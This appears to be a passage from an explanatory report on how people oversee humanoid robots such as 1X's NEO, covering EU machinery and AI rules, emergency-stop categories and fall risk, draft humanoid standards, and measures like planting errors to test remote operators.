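The regulation is less certain to cover NEO. It excludes many household appliances that come under other product laws, and a robot that folds laundry and tidies shelves might count as one. In that case, the new AI requirements for machinery wouldn't cover it either, and Article 14 might still apply to it directly. Two humanoids with similar bodies could then be subject to different oversight rules because one works in a kitchen and the other in a warehouse. 1X is selling NEO mainly in the United States at first, where these European rules don't apply.

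### When stopping the robot makes it fall

An ordinary emergency stop cuts a machine's power. This makes a robot arm bolted to the floor safer, but it can make a humanoid fall if the robot uses its motors to stay upright. Prather and Keller (2025), in *A Pathway Study for Future Humanoid Standards*, warn that a collapsing humanoid could trap a pet, a toddler or an elderly person. They put the average humanoid at 163 centimetres tall and 66 kilograms.

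If a robot of that size toppled like a rigid pole from a lean of five degrees, it would hit the floor in about 1.2 seconds, with its head moving at about 7 metres per second. If its joints went limp, it would crumple instead, which is still dangerous for anyone underneath. NEO would hit the floor with less than half the energy because it is much lighter, and its soft covering should also help. Fortune reports that NEO sometimes falls over even when nobody has stopped it.

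Engineers distinguish three categories of stop, which would have very different effects on a humanoid:

| Stop | What happens to the power | What a balancing humanoid would do |
|---|---|---|
| Category 0 | It goes off immediately | Fall |
| Category 1 | It goes off after a controlled stop | Sit or kneel, then shut down |
| Category 2 | It stays on | Stand still and keep balancing |

Standards for machine controls accept only categories 0 and 1 as emergency stops. For a humanoid, category 1 is clearly better when it works. But sitting down takes time and requires working legs and a working balance controller. If one of those has failed, the robot may fall whichever stop is used, so it also needs a light body or enough space around it.

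The Machinery Regulation leaves room for a controlled stop. Its general rules require an emergency stop to end the danger as quickly as possible without creating additional risks, and allow it to trigger protective movements. A robot that sat down before switching off could meet this requirement, but one that lost power near a child probably couldn't. However, these rules don't cover a machine's travel, which has separate rules. That distinction works for a forklift but less well for a humanoid, which uses the same legs to travel and to stay upright.

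The rule that a remote-controlled machine must stop "automatically and immediately" when it loses its signal is similarly awkward. If NEO's connection drops while an Expert is making it carry a pan, it should probably stand still and keep holding the pan, but an engineer who takes the rule literally might make it switch off.

To press a button on the robot's back, a person has to stand within about 1.6 metres of the robot, where it may fall on them. This risk reduces one of the advantages of being in the room with a robot. A button on the wall or a handheld remote would be safer, if people could find it in time.

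Safety standards could settle many of these details, but the relevant one isn't finished. According to MTA, a British manufacturing trade association, the standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes balancing robots, the one for service robots doesn't cover industrial sites, and the one for industrial robots doesn't cover the risks of moving around. ISO (2025), the international standards body, published a new edition of the industrial robot standard in February 2025.

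To fill the gap, ISO is drafting ISO 25785-1, a standard for industrial robots that need active control to keep their balance and could become unstable without power. It had reached the committee draft stage by June 2026. Novanta, a technology supplier helping to write it, describes a three-year timeline that began in July 2025, so the standard may not be ready until about the middle of 2028. DIN, the German standards body, lists a matching European standard, also in preparation.

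The draft would cover a robot like Digit in a warehouse closed to the public, but not NEO in a home. It also excludes robots whose speed and direction are controlled solely by a person. That exclusion makes some sense because an operator can take responsibility for where the robot goes, but few operators could keep a humanoid balanced by hand, and a fall is just as hard when the robot is teleoperated.

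### A means to catch errors, but no proof

None of these European rules clearly requires a company to show that its overseers catch errors. Article 14 comes closest by requiring that people can oversee a system "effectively". A regulator could argue that oversight isn't effective if people miss most of the errors. But the article also lists what overseers must be able to do, and a company could probably satisfy that list with a good display, clear instructions and a stop button. The Machinery Regulation similarly requires a complete view of the machine but no test of what people notice. The safety driver in the Tempe crash had a clear view of the road and a brake pedal but didn't brake in time.

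One reason to write the rules this way is that how many errors people catch depends on their training, their workload and the site, which the robot's maker doesn't control. Another is that a single pass mark would make little sense, because missing one error in ten might be tolerable for a robot that sorts towels but not for one that lifts patients.

But a rule could require companies to measure their overseers' performance without setting a pass mark. Airport security already uses software that adds images of weapons to X-ray scans and records whether screeners spot them. The Commission still has to write the oversight requirements for AI in machinery, so it could include something similar before August 2028.

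### Measures that companies could take now

There is little direct evidence on what would help people supervise humanoids. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that most focused on physical safety, such as avoiding collisions and coping with falls. Companies would have to rely partly on evidence from other machines and on simple arithmetic.

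Planting errors is the most promising measure, because it would produce the missing evidence. A company could occasionally insert a recorded or simulated mistake into the video that its remote staff watch. If the staff caught all 60 planted errors, the company could be about 95% confident that they miss fewer than one in 20 errors of that kind. If they caught 42, the best estimate of their catch rate would be 70%, plus or minus about 12 percentage points. The company would also have to count how often staff stopped the robot when it was acting correctly.

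The results could still be too optimistic. If planted errors are much more common than real ones, staff will expect them and watch more closely. Designers can also plant only the kinds of error they have thought of. Testing people in the same room as the robot is harder, because the robot has to make a real mistake, such as bringing the wrong mug. The staged fire suggests that a harmless mistake won't necessarily make people more careful, so planted errors may be better for measuring oversight than for improving it.

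Lights that show who is in control are cheap and already exist. NEO has rings around its ears that light up when a person is operating it remotely, according to Gadget Review. But a guest may not know what the lights mean, and they leave no record once the chore is over. It would be useful to add a written record of each chore, who or what did it, and whether it succeeded, so that residents could judge the AI on its own results. In experiments by Jones and colleagues, people generally had to learn the correct answers before they would follow an adviser with a poor track record less often, which suggests that a record without outcomes would do little good. Nobody seems to have tested such a record on a home robot.

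Limits on the number of robots per operator should depend on whether the operator watches the robots or waits for requests. The table is based on the assumptions that an operator who watches views each robot's video for five seconds in turn, that a mistake is visible for three seconds, and that each robot needs two minutes of help every half hour.

| Robots per operator | Chance that the operator is looking during any part of a mistake | Share of time the operator spends helping, if they only answer requests |
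|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 7% |
| 2 | 80% | 13% |
| 5 | 32% | 33% |
| 10 | 16% | 67% |
| 20 | 8% | More requests than one person can handle |

A person watching ten robots would miss most brief mistakes, even if they recognised every one they saw. A person answering requests from ten robots could just about keep up, but two-thirds of urgent requests would arrive while they were busy with another robot. Setting the right limit would require real figures for how often robots fail and how long help takes. Assigning each operator a single robot may not be ideal, because it could encourage automation complacency.

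Making robots look less human is the measure with the weakest support. In the experiments described earlier, a humanlike appearance made little difference to how far people followed a robot, so giving NEO a blander head might change very little. Prather and Keller do believe that a lifelike form encourages overtrust, and people who see humanlike hands may plausibly expect human dexterity. Giving buyers a list of the chores the robot can do alone, with its success rate at each, would probably do more good than changing its appearance.
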